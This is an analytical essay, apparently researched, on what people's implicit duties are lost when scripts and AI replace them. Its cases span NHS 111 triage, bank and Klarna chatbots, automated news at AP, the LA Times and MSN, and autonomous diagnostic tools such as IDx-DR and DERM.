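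About 19% of all callers in the sample went to an emergency department, compared with 20.8% of those who got the handlers' two-hour warning, so within this group the warning barely predicted who would go. The clinicians' warning was much more informative, but clinicians also missed more of the people who did go, including some of the sickest. Of the 3,003 patients whom hospital staff judged to need immediate or very urgent care, clinicians had told fewer than a quarter to get care within an hour.

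The comparison probably makes both groups look more accurate than they were. The sample includes only callers whom NHS 111 had passed on for urgent care, so it leaves out most of those whom handlers had wrongly told to look after themselves. Sexton and colleagues cite a study by Lewis and colleagues in which 11% of patients given self-care advice went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Hospital staff judged that 88% of those who went had urgent needs. The clinicians were the last to speak to patients, and someone who has just heard from a nurse that there is no hurry is less likely to go to hospital, which makes the nurse's prediction look better. The clinicians also used different triage software, Odyssey, so the gap doesn't reflect training alone.

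*Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* (Sexton, Atherton and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the same calls, found that clinicians made 74% of calls less urgent and 12% more urgent. When handlers had told callers to get care within an hour, clinicians lowered the urgency 92% of the time, and in 17% of those calls they lowered it all the way to self-care. They shortened the timeframe to two hours or less for 9% of the calls that handlers had marked for care within 24 hours. Clinicians were most likely to raise the urgency for callers with chest pain or breathlessness.

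Clinicians also disagreed with one another, so these figures don't simply show them correcting the script. The middle half of clinicians marked anywhere from 38% to 70% of their calls as needing care within six hours. All the clinicians used the same software, but after adjusting for patients' symptoms, age and other factors, Sexton and colleagues found that which clinician took the call was by far the strongest predictor of an urgent outcome. The later study found the same kind of variation in possible misses. Of 7,931 patients who were admitted to a hospital bed within a day, clinicians had told 18.6% that they could wait more than six hours. Some of these stays may have been precautionary, since 63% of those patients went home within a day.

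The script is consistent and misses fewer urgent cases than clinicians do, but it sends many people to doctors and hospitals unnecessarily. Clinicians send fewer people and choose them better, but a patient's chances depend on who answers the call. England's health service moved the decision from nurses to a script, and now also pays nurses to triage about half of the calls again.

### Reassurance, and a service with no handler

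NHS Direct nurses also reassured people. Many callers were unsure whether they needed to see anyone, and a nurse could tell them how to manage at home. Turner and colleagues noted in 2012 that NHS 111 concentrated on directing people to the right place and put less emphasis on reassurance and self-care advice. They warned that this would matter more once NHS Direct closed and its callers moved to NHS 111.

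The change was known, so nobody dropped the duty by accident, and there is only weak evidence that losing it did harm. The three pilots run by NHS Direct used nurses more and sent a larger share of callers away without a referral, but researchers could not detect any resulting fall in costs or in the use of other services. In a survey of NHS 111 callers, 73% of respondents said they were very satisfied and another 19% quite satisfied, although only 41% replied. Satisfaction is an imperfect proxy here, since some patients praised the service for sending an ambulance that a reviewer thought they did not need.

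Since 2017, patients have also been able to answer the questions themselves on NHS 111 online, which uses a version of the same software. No handler is there to hear if a user is struggling for breath. *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service in England* gives the results of 661,987 sessions completed in April 2024. The software directed 10% of users to an ambulance, 11% to emergency treatment and 43% to primary care, such as a family doctor. It advised only 8% on managing at home. These figures do not show that the website is more cautious than the phone line, because people who go online may be sicker or healthier than those who ring.

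### Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

Companies that replace call center staff with AI often say, as the health service did, that it handles routine calls so that people can deal with the rest. Two of the best-known reversals are weaker evidence about lost duties than they seem.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, but it reversed the decision the following month. The bank told Information Age that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs had not been redundant. It apologized to the staff and let them choose between staying, moving to another job in the bank and leaving with a payment.

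The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that the bank had claimed the bot was reducing call volume. Union members said that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. According to the union, managers then admitted that they had not properly considered that the increase would last several months.

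If the union's account is right, the bank miscounted its workload. Answering calls is the most visible and easily measured part of a call center job, so the bank could have made this mistake even if its staff had no unlisted duties. Call volume might have risen because the bot left problems unsolved and customers called again. That would be closer to a dropped duty, but neither the bank nor the union gave evidence of it.

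In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reported that the company was recruiting so that customers could always reach a person.

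The return to human staff was small. Siemiatkowski mentioned two new freelance agents, who were part of a trial that let people choose their own hours. Klarna kept its policy of not replacing employees who left, and a spokesperson said, "we're very much still AI-first." The company was adding people to back up the chatbot, much as the health service had used nurses to back up its script. Other employers, including IBM, have also rehired after replacing staff with AI.

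Klarna's admission is better evidence of lost duties than the bank's, because it concerned the quality of the work rather than the amount. But Siemiatkowski did not say what had got worse. It might have been patience with confused customers, discretion to waive fees, or the accuracy of answers. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the bot in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person. He called it a filter in front of customer support. By his account, the bot did a narrow job properly, and customers with unusual problems depended on there being enough people to help them.

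### Callers who do not ask for help

Some callers need something different from what they request. Suppose a man calls his bank to raise his transfer limit while a fraudster on another phone tells him what to say. The request is routine, and he has the right password. A clerk who hears him repeating someone else's phrases might stop and ask who the money is for. His family would be glad of that question, even if asking it wasn't in the clerk's job description. A system that only completes requests would carry out its listed task by raising the limit, and would help the fraudster.

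Human staff miss such things too, and a fixed script can bring out problems that a caller plays down. *A qualitative study of employees' opinions on establishing a generic call-centre* cites research suggesting that compulsory decision software may protect patients who understate their symptoms. Some staff interviewed for the study worried that the software would send patients who exaggerate to a doctor unnecessarily. A clinician who trusts a caller's tone of voice may misjudge both kinds of patient.

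Sexton and colleagues found that clinicians on the health line were more likely to underestimate the needs of patients who were later admitted to hospital when the call lasted less than five minutes or came between midnight and 6 a.m. Short calls may leave too little time for a patient to mention what matters, although clinicians may also keep a call short because the patient sounds well. After accounting for other factors, the researchers found no sign that clinicians missed more among poorer patients.

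People can also drop out before anyone notices them. The NAO reported in 2002 that older people, ethnic minorities, disadvantaged groups and people with disabilities used NHS Direct less or knew less about it, although they needed it at least as much as others. In 2022 nearly 3.7 million callers to NHS 111, or almost 18%, hung up before they spoke to anyone, according to *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call prior to triage*. Long queues can cause a service to lose vulnerable callers whether a person or a machine answers.

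Results from NHS Pathways do not transfer directly to current AI systems. A language model can respond to whatever a caller says, so it may recognize fear or confusion that a fixed list of questions would never bring up. It also needs a way to pass the case to someone with more authority or skill. Orosz's test suggests that Klarna's bot did this readily when a question went beyond its documents. But a bot like that would have no such reason to pass on the call from the man with the fraudster on the line, because his question is easy to answer.

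The figures in the two company cases would not reveal this kind of failure. Commonwealth Bank and its union argued over the number of calls, and Klarna weighed cost against a general idea of quality. If a customer loses his savings after a quick and pleasant call, the call still counts as one handled at low cost, and he might even give it a good rating.

### California's right to reach a person

California has responded by giving customers a legal right to ask for a human. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on September 28, 2026, and PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue that serve customers in the state. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) has the full text.

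A covered company must give customers a simple way to ask for a human agent, by phone or in a chat, during its regular business hours. It must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep any later wait to 15 minutes and the total to an hour. A company may not present its chatbot as human, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.

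The law's obligations are weaker than they sound. A company meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable measures designed to comply. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers cannot sue under the law. It exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, consumer reporting agencies, and some telephone and water services that already follow state rules. It also doesn't cover services with a free option that users can later pay to upgrade.

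Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Its author had proposed a five-minute limit, and *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces Right to Human Customer Service Act* (2026), from the assemblymember's office, argued that being unable to reach a person "can have serious consequences" for people seeking housing, health care or utilities. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the March version in a letter that called the requirements "vastly infeasible and onerous" and predicted that the cost would affect the quality of service (CalChamber, 2026). Both statements are advocacy and are not evidence of how customers will fare. Some suppliers have already adapted. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes.

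The right should help customers who know that the chatbot has failed them. It would probably have helped the family who wanted a district nurse if they had been dealing with a covered company. It will do less for people who do not realize they need help, such as the man with the fraudster on the other phone, because the 15 minutes start only when the customer asks.

A customer who reaches a person may also find that the person has no discretion. The law defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support for the company, and it does not require the agent to be able to depart from a script. A company could comply by connecting the customer to someone who reads the same questions as the chatbot and has no more power to skip them.

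## How automated news narrowed reporting and editing

Software that writes news from a data feed receives only the feed, whereas an NHS 111 call handler could at least hear what a caller said beyond the answers to the script. Newsrooms first used this software for company results, sports scores and earthquakes, where the facts arrive as numbers in fixed fields, and it has done much of that work well. But a feed has no field for a reporter's doubt about a number, and the software will not hold a story back unless someone has written a rule for doing so.

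### An earnings story from feed to wire

Until 2014 the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that sells stories to other outlets, wrote about 300 stories a quarter by hand on the quarterly results of American public companies. That summer, AP announced in Colford's *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories* that it would produce up to 4,400 automated stories a quarter.

The system used Wordsmith, a program from a company called Automated Insights. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* describes how it produced a story:

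1. Collect the numbers. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research, a data company, go through regulatory filings, share prices and press releases, and put the figures AP has requested into a feed.
2. Choose a storyline. Philana Patterson, an AP business editor who had written thousands of earnings stories, worked out with colleagues which questions should decide this. Did the company make a profit or a loss? Did it beat, meet or miss analysts' expectations? Did it do better than a year earlier?
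3. Set thresholds. A reporter who knows an industry has a general idea of when a result is surprising. AP had to give Wordsmith exact ranges for a large or small gap between results and expectations. These affect the choice of words and whether a miss goes in the headline.
4. Assemble the text. Wordsmith inserts the numbers into phrases from a fixed stock that follows AP's style, and produces 150 to 300 words.
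5. Publish. Editors checked every story in the first quarter. By September 2015 most went out without anyone at AP reading them first.

Reporters normally make the judgment calls in steps 2 and 3 while looking at one company's results, but AP's staff had to make them in advance for every company at once. Patterson admitted that the staff could still miss some variables, however many they tried to foresee.

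AP also deliberately left the main factors behind a trend out of its automated stories. Human reporters often include them, as did other Wordsmith customers, but AP decided that this would put accuracy at risk. It kept people working on the companies that mattered most. Staff always added reporting to the stories on 80 of them, and editors reviewed the stories on another 220. That makes 300, the number of reports AP used to write by hand. If these are largely the same companies, AP reporters had covered few of the others before automation.

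### What AP gained

By January 2015 AP was publishing more than 3,000 earnings stories a quarter, ten times as many as before, according to White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*. Many of the new stories covered smaller companies that AP had dropped during the cutbacks of the 2000s, although they were large employers in the towns its customers served. Local papers could then add their own reporting to these stories. In Battle Creek, Michigan, where Kellogg is one of the biggest employers, the Enquirer's reporters took AP's story and added what the results meant for the town.

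The saving in reporters' time is less clear than the growth in stories. Patterson told White that automation had freed about 20% of the time staff had been spending on earnings reports, but Nieman Reports gives the figure as 20% of the whole business desk's time. If earnings reports took up a quarter of the desk's time, for example, automation would have freed only 5% of it by Patterson's account. AP said it would cut no jobs, and its business editor could point to a reporter who, because of the change, had time to visit stem cell clinics and write about how little oversight they received.

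AP also said the automated stories had far fewer errors than those written by people. That is plausible, since AP's standards editor described the old job of juggling figures under pressure as "a prescription for mistakes". But Patterson declined to give exact error rates, and AP was not neutral because it had invested in Automated Insights.

Someone reading the stories before publication might have caught one of the errors that got through. In July 2015 Netflix split each of its shares into seven. The data feed did not reflect the split, and the automated story reported that the share price had fallen 71% and that earnings per share had missed expectations. In fact the value of a shareholding had more than doubled since January. A share that doubles in price and then splits into seven sells for two sevenths of its old price, which looks like a fall of about 71%.

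Patterson blamed the data, and said that by then AP had traced only two published errors to the algorithm itself. But the system didn't flag extreme values. A business reporter would probably have questioned the figure, since a real collapse in Netflix's share price would have been one of the biggest stories of the day. AP issued a correction, though uncorrected copies stayed online. A rule that held back any story with a price change above some limit would restore this check with little effort.

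### Ten journalists try the software

In *When Reporters Get Hands-on with Robo-writing*, Thurman, Doerr and Kunert (2017) let ten journalists from the BBC, CNN, Thomson Reuters, Trinity Mirror and The Sun try similar software. In London workshops lasting about two and a half hours, the journalists built story templates from data on employment, crime or soccer. A template is a text with gaps for names and numbers. It can also have branches, so that one sentence appears if a figure has risen and another if it has fallen. The researchers watched from behind a one-way mirror and then interviewed everyone.

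The crime data showed that police recorded 58,175 crimes in London in February 2016, down from 60,269 in January. A template that compared the two totals would report a fall of 3.5%. Two of the journalists noticed that February was two days shorter. Crimes per day had risen 3.2%, from about 1,944 to 2,006. The crime reporter from The Sun suggested that if the police published such figures without a daily average, they might be trying to manipulate the numbers.

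A programmer could easily add daily averages to the template and fix every later February story, but only because someone had already been suspicious of this one.

Following up on an answer is harder to automate. A BBC journalist complained that "you can't get a reaction to those numbers", because the template has to be written before the numbers come out. A Reuters journalist gave the example of a feed that can report that the European Central Bank has left interest rates unchanged, but not how its president answered questions or what bankers told reporters off the record. A CNN sports journalist pointed to a match between West Ham and Manchester United. A soccer feed can record 2,000 events on the pitch and still leave out the riot beforehand, or that West Ham were playing their last game at a ground they had used for 112 years.

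Thurman and colleagues identified six limitations from their interviews. The software relied on a single stream of data, which was one-dimensional and hard to question. The stories lacked a human angle, their writers had to predict the main point, and it was difficult to work creatively with the numbers. Most of these limitations concern what goes into the software rather than how well it writes.

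The journalists were commenting on a technology that might replace some of them, and had used one product for an afternoon or so. The researchers had invited 641 people, and 22 showed interest. The two data journalists were more optimistic than the rest, and several participants saw uses for the software. One mentioned a feed showing that Leicester City could win a match with only 30% possession, and thought it had "opened up a rich seam" of questions for a reporter. An executive at another supplier told the researchers that its product could detect missing information and values beyond a threshold, the kind of check AP lacked for Netflix.

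Current language models can work without templates and take several sources at once. A newsroom can ask one to look for anything odd in a set of crime figures, but the newsroom still has to ask, and then give someone time to call the police about anything the model finds.

### An earthquake from 1925

The Los Angeles Times has a program called Quakebot that writes short reports from US Geological Survey earthquake alerts. If a quake is above a set magnitude, originally 3.0, Quakebot copies the details into a template and places the draft in the paper's publishing system for an editor to review. The story can be online within five minutes.

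In June 2017, the Los Angeles Times' Quakebot reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. According to iMediaEthics' *No LA earthquake*, researchers at the California Institute of Technology had been updating details of the old quake in the USGS database. The year changed from 1925 to 2025 in the agency's email system, which then sent out an alert. The newspaper published the story and an automated tweet, then corrected the story and deleted the tweet.

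There were several reasons to doubt the alert. It was dated eight years in the future, which is why few other newsrooms reacted to it, according to a BBC report, *California earthquake alarm sounded*. CBS News noted that no seismologist had reviewed the information. The Times later added to its article that people in the Los Angeles area would have felt such a quake before the email arrived. An editor in the city who had felt no shaking could therefore have dismissed the story.

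The missing duty was to compare the alert with what else an editor knew. Yet the paper told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews every Quakebot post before publication. If an editor reviewed this one, the check failed even though the redesign had kept it. By then Quakebot had covered hundreds of earthquakes without a known mistake of this size, so an editor may have stopped expecting one. The paper also described the tweet as automated, which suggests that not everything went through the same review. The USGS responded by requiring a person to confirm such alerts before they go out, which protects every newsroom that uses them.

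The error was embarrassing, and the paper admitted it within hours. But the service can also tell readers about a real earthquake minutes after it happens, including at night, and few readers would want to give that up.

### MSN without its contract editors

Software for earnings and earthquake stories took over some of the writing, and Microsoft automated the choice of what to publish on its news site, MSN. MSN republishes articles from other outlets and shares the advertising revenue with them. In 2018 the site had more than 800 editors, who chose the stories, rewrote headlines, picked photographs and arranged the page.

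In 2020 Microsoft ended the contracts of many of these editors and turned to automation. Tobitt (2020), in *27 jobs lost at PA as Microsoft cancels contract to use AI*, reported the cuts in Britain. In the United States about 50 contractors lost their jobs, according to The Chronicle's *Microsoft is cutting dozens of MSN news production workers*. These contractors had also planned content and kept editorial calendars for partner sites. Microsoft's full-time producers, who did similar work, kept their jobs at that point.

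One of the British editors told Tobitt about a rule against pictures of terrorists, crime scenes or anything graphic. MSN opens automatically with Microsoft's browser, so a five-year-old could see whatever was on the page. The editor could not see how anyone would program the rule into software. Although the rule was part of the editorial guidelines, it could still be lost if the software could not apply it.

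The best-known early mistake came within about a week of the news of the cuts, when the software illustrated a story about the singer Jade Thirlwall's experience of racism with a photograph of Leigh-Anne Pinnock, her bandmate in Little Mix. Both women are of mixed race. An editor should check who is in a picture, and the check mattered more than usual in a story about racism. People also make this mistake. Thirlwall, who did not know that software had chosen the photograph, said the two of them were mixed up "ALL THE TIME".

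The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s robot editor confuses mixed-race Little Mix singers* also reports that the remaining editors could not stop the software from selecting stories. Their managers told them to watch for articles about the mistake and delete any that appeared on MSN, and warned that the software might publish them again. Readers were arguably better off seeing this criticism of Microsoft, but the same arrangement would have left an editor unable to keep a false or cruel story off the page.

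In October 2023, MSN republished a Guardian article about Lilie James, a 21-year-old woman found dead at a school in Sydney, and software added a tasteless poll asking readers whether they thought her death was murder, an accident or suicide. O'Sullivan and Gordon report in *How Microsoft is making a mess of the news* that the Guardian's parent company had already asked Microsoft not to apply experimental AI to its journalism. Microsoft said the poll should not have appeared and switched off polls on all news articles.

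The automated polls were closer to a new task done without a person's restraint than to an editor's duty that the software dropped, because vetting such polls had never been anyone's job. Anyone who had read the article would have known that a poll was inappropriate. Microsoft's remedy removed the harmless polls along with the offensive ones and did not restore that judgment.

An editor's most important duty on a site like MSN is deciding what not to publish, and this work leaves nothing on the page to count. In 2023, MSN carried a false report that a San Francisco politician had resigned, a false claim that President Biden had fallen asleep during a moment of silence, and an obituary of a former basketball player under the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". Some of the stories came from obscure sites that gave little information about who ran them. Ryn Pfeuffer, who edited for MSN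 until 2020, told O'Sullivan and Gordon that her team would never have featured such sites prominently.

Former editors have an incentive to think well of their own work, and a site this large would make some mistakes under any system. Without error rates from before and after 2020, these cases cannot show that mistakes became more common. Microsoft refused to say how many people still edited the site. It blamed the recent problem on low-quality articles from contributors, and said that in 2020 it had begun moving to a feed tailored to each reader, which no team of editors could have assembled by hand. A tailored feed may benefit readers, but someone still needs to decide which publishers to allow into it.

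### Reporters who do not write

Cleveland.com, the online home of the Plain Dealer newspaper, uses AI to draft some articles but leaves the reporting to people. It advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025 and filled the post in January 2026. A reporter sends notes and quotations to the specialist, who prompts a version of ChatGPT to turn them into an article, checks it, and returns it to the reporter for final review. The newsroom has used this process mostly for short, simple stories from three suburban counties, including some rewritten press releases.

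Long before AI, newspapers had rewrite desks, where a journalist took a call from a reporter in the field and turned the notes into a story. But the rewrite journalist could also ask the reporter questions, such as what time a fire had started. Cleveland's human specialist can still do that, if the workload allows.

The editor, Chris Quinn, argues that reporters should spend their time on what AI cannot do, such as having coffee with a mayor or a police chief. He says dropping writing has freed a workday a week for each reporter. The newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71, and Quinn told an Axios reporter, as quoted by Poynter, that the paper uses AI "because we don't have resources to do it any other way". The new desk has restored some local coverage that disappeared when the paper closed its suburban offices.

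The newsroom's best example is the reporter Hannah Drown, who used the time to sit at kitchen tables in rural Lorain County with families who feared losing their farmland to industry. An AI tool that scans transcripts of school board meetings also alerted her to overcrowding at a high school, which led to a larger feature about a farming town under strain. Drown says she still outlines her stories and decides what the news is, so the AI has taken over less of her thinking than the phrase "removing writing" suggests.

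The newsroom supplied all the figures, and they are hard to reconcile. Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) quotes an editor who says that reporters produce the same number of stories a week as before and have gained a day. But Quinn told Oremus and Nover (2026), in *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*, that reporters in the three counties must now file four stories a day. Both can be true only if those reporters were already filing at about that rate, or if the first claim is an average over a larger group. A quota of four stories a day would also leave reporters less time to interview people at their kitchen tables.

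Four current and former journalists told Oremus and Nover that the growing use of AI had hurt quality and morale. One said that stories went out with minimal checks. Quinn denied this and said that a reporter and an editor review every AI draft. His colleague acknowledged that the AI makes errors, most often in quotations, but said none had reached publication. Another journalist was surprised to be criticized in a performance review for using AI too little. If managers treat AI use as a sign of good work, reporters have a reason to give the AI stories they would do better to write themselves.

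Critics also worry about how reporting changes when reporters no longer write. The rewrite desk turned Drown's notes on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers into a 600-word article. Suppose the notes for a story like that did not say who had missed a payment. A reporter writing the article would get stuck and call someone to find out. A language model can write a smooth paragraph that avoids the question, and a reporter checking it for errors will find none, because every statement in it is true. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies AI in journalism at Northwestern University, told Oremus and Nover that AI also struggles to judge how credible a source is, what matters to a community and what a story's main point should be.

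The argument is persuasive for a complicated story and weaker for a rewritten press release, where there may be no gap to find. Reporters could also find gaps without writing the story themselves. The specialist could ask the model to list unanswered questions before it drafts anything, and some reporters might find that list more useful than writing a first draft. Cleveland's figures count stories and days, so they cannot show whether writing helps reporters find gaps. A better test would have reporters write some stories themselves and send in notes for others, then compare how often they went back to a source.

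The tools also deprive young journalists of training, according to one staff member. A recent graduate withdrew an application for a reporting fellowship after learning that it involved no writing. Quinn has suggested giving the rewrite post to new graduates so that they learn what makes a good story. That could work, although they would be learning from other people's notes.

Quinn says he does not intend to reduce the number of journalists. McClatchy, which owns 30 newspapers, laid off many of its journalists in September 2026 while turning to AI. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that the Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. In Tacoma, Washington, the company cut the reporter who covered city hall and the local schools. McClatchy made these cuts openly, and the staff knew at once what they had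 lost. Software like Cleveland's could still scan the transcripts of Tacoma's school board meetings for signs of an overcrowded school, but the paper would have to find another reporter to visit the school.

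## What is lost when a diagnostic test answers only one question

Doctors sometimes find something important while looking for something else, which is called an incidental finding. A dermatologist who sees a patient about a mole on the arm may notice a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, on the back. Software that answers a single question cannot make such a finding, even if it answers that question more accurately than a doctor would. How much patients lose depends on how often there is something else to find and whether anyone else will look for it.

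### Two photographs of each eye

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any medical specialty that could reach a diagnostic result without a doctor interpreting the images. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Systematic screening prevents 95% of the resulting vision loss, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, but eye specialists are scarce, patients miss appointments and some doctors do not refer them. With IDx-DR, a clinic can test people during an ordinary visit.

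According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a clinic worker takes two photographs of each eye with one approved model of camera. One is centered on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the macula, which provides sharp central vision. Software on a remote server checks that the photographs are good enough and then gives one of two results. The results, as listed in CLP Magazine, are that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and needs a referral to an eye care professional, or that the patient does not and should repeat the test in 12 months.

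The company tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. At the same visit, a professional photographer took wider images through dilated pupils and scanned the macula for swelling, and three expert readers graded the results. Of the 819 people with usable results from both methods, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%.

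The company had deliberately recruited some patients with high blood sugar, who are more likely to have the disease. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports figures of 87.2% and 90.7% after correcting for this, barely different from the uncorrected ones. The system detected everyone in the more severe stages of retinopathy, but it missed three of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the center of the macula.

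An eye specialist will usually also measure the pressure inside the eye, check the lens for cataracts, look at the optic nerve for signs of glaucoma, and dilate the pupils to see more of the retina. According to its label, IDx-DR detects only diabetic retinopathy, and patients should not rely on it to find any other disease. People with diabetes may have a higher risk of glaucoma, so the label advises them to see an eye care provider about that separately. One of the two photographs is centered on the optic disc, where a specialist would look for glaucoma damage, so it may show signs of the disease that the software has no way to report.

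Cataracts can at least be detected indirectly, because a cloudy lens may make the photographs too poor to analyze, even after drops to widen the pupil. The clinic then gets no result, and under the software's label the patient should go to an eye care provider, since the cause could be a cataract or serious retinopathy. In the trial, the software rejected the photographs of 38 people whom the experts could grade, and 10 of them had more than mild retinopathy.

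In authorizing the system, the FDA assumed that specialists would keep examining patients. When it weighed the harm from missed cases, the agency noted that doctors advise all patients to see their eye care professional as usual, so these annual examinations would catch some of the retinopathy that the software missed. But the agency also counted better access to screening among the main benefits, and the people who gain most from better access are those who do not get annual examinations.

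A patient who has never seen an eye specialist loses nothing by having the photographs taken and may keep their sight because of them. But a patient who used to see a specialist every year may stop going after hearing at the family doctor's office that the eye test was negative and the next one is in 12 months. The checks for glaucoma and cataracts would then stop too, although neither the clinic nor the company decided to end them. The trial could not show how many patients would do this, because it tested people at a single visit. It also measured accuracy only for diabetic eye disease, so it cannot show how many of the 900 had other eye problems.

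Newer systems are not necessarily broader. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, describe three trials of a competing system, AEYE-DS, on more than 1,200 patients. It too detects more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy. The makers of IDx-DR have since developed LumineticsGo, which works with a cheaper handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* explains that LumineticsGo takes one image of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. That should help it reach more clinics, but it also leaves less in the picture for anyone to notice.

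A developer could train software to report several diseases from the same photographs, but the FDA requires makers of these devices to measure sensitivity and specificity for each result the device reports. If a disease affected one participant in 100, a trial the size of IDx-DR's would include only nine people with it, too few to show how reliably the software finds it. The requirement protects patients from untested claims but makes every additional answer expensive. Specialists can mention something odd without first passing such a test, so the value of what they notice is hard to compare with the software's accuracy.

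### One mole at a time

Skin cancer software in England narrows the examination in a similar way, though some of the narrowing came before the software. UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year from primary care, according to the *Committee discussion* from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments and technologies to use. About 60% of these referrals, or 720,000, are urgent ones for suspected skin cancer. Only 6% of the urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so about 677,000 a year do not.

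Skin Analytics makes software called DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) to shorten that queue. NICE's *The technologies* describes how it works. After a referral, someone photographs the lesion using a smartphone with a magnifying attachment and uploads the image. DERM analyzes it to help decide whether a dermatologist needs to assess the patient further.

In May 2025, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* conditionally approved the software DERM for NHS use for three years, while researchers gather more evidence on whether it works and is worth the money. Building Better Healthcare's *AI skin cancer detection system gets recommended for conditional NHS use* reported that hospitals can use it with or without a health professional reviewing the lesions it classifies as non-cancer. Where nobody reviews them, the software can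 in effect discharge a patient from the urgent pathway. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left its recommendations unchanged.

Daly (2025), the founder of Skin Analytics, wrote in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* that DERM was the only AI the NHS could deploy autonomously using its core funding. He noted an exception for patients with the two darkest of the six skin types in the standard classification, who should have a dermatologist's review after DERM's assessment. This makes the assessment of a photographed lesion safer for those patients, but it does not help with lesions that nobody photographed.

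A dermatologist who sees a patient in person can examine the rest of the skin. This matters because people cannot easily see their own backs, and the mole that worries them is not always the most dangerous one. DERM works within teledermatology services, which had already lost this wider examination when photographs replaced the appointment. A dermatologist in those services decides from the photographs, but might ask to see the patient if the referral contains a worrying detail. DERM therefore deprives patients of a full skin examination only if they would otherwise have had an appointment.

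How much is lost depends on how often a full examination finds a melanoma that nobody had noticed. A NICE director told Building Better Healthcare that DERM could halve the number of urgent referrals that reach dermatologists. Across the UK, that would be about 360,000 fewer people a year. Suppose all of them would otherwise have had a full examination, and that it would have revealed an unnoticed melanoma in one person in 1,000. Using the software instead would leave 360 melanomas a year undetected unless somebody else found them. At one in 10,000, the number would be 36. Both rates are hypothetical. The published share of referrals that turn out to be cancer does not show which is more realistic, because it counts cancers in the lesion that prompted the referral together with cancers that a dermatologist found elsewhere.

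In return, a shorter urgent queue should bring earlier treatment for the about 43,000 people in it each year who do have cancer. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* lists shorter waits and more time for dermatologists among DERM's potential benefits. Full examinations also have drawbacks, since a doctor who looks at every mole will sometimes cut out a harmless one.

### When doctors stopped visiting radiology

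Until the 1990s, a doctor who wanted to see a patient's X-ray usually had to walk to the radiology department, because the film was there. The radiologist who had read it was there too. In *Has Technology Ruined the Radiology Profession?*, Wachter (2015) recalls that everyone at his Philadelphia teaching hospital in the 1980s, from students to transplant surgeons, took films to the same professor to hear what he made of them.

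The Baltimore Veterans Affairs Medical Center was an early adopter of a digital system that let doctors see images on screens around the hospital. *Impact of filmless radiology on frequency of clinician consultations with radiologists* (Reiner, Siegel and colleagues, 1999) compared how often doctors consulted radiologists in person before and after the change. The rate fell by 82% for ordinary X-rays and by 44% for cross-sectional imaging, such as CT scans. The department was doing more examinations than before. Siegel, Reiner and Knight, in *Reengineering Workflow*, give the rates for ordinary X-rays as 13% before and 2.4% after, a bigger drop than they had expected. Wachter writes that the drop happened "without any changes in policy or very much forethought".

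Doctors probably made many of these trips only to look at an image, such as a film of a broken wrist, which they could later do on a screen on the ward. The smaller fall in visits for CT scans, which are harder to interpret, suggests that doctors kept going when they needed help. But during the visits doctors had also learned how sure the radiologist was and what to do next, and radiologists had learned things about the patient that were not on the request form. One radiologist quoted by Wachter missed being able to ask visiting doctors "what's really going on with the patient".

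The anthropologist Allison Tillack, who observed radiologists at an academic hospital for a year, explained why a written report cannot easily replace talking with a radiologist. Doctors deal with uncertainty partly through hunches, second-guessing and colleagues' opinions, which they will share in private but not put in a medical record. She also found that clinicians were less likely to trust interpretations from radiologists they had rarely or never met, as AuntMinnie reported.

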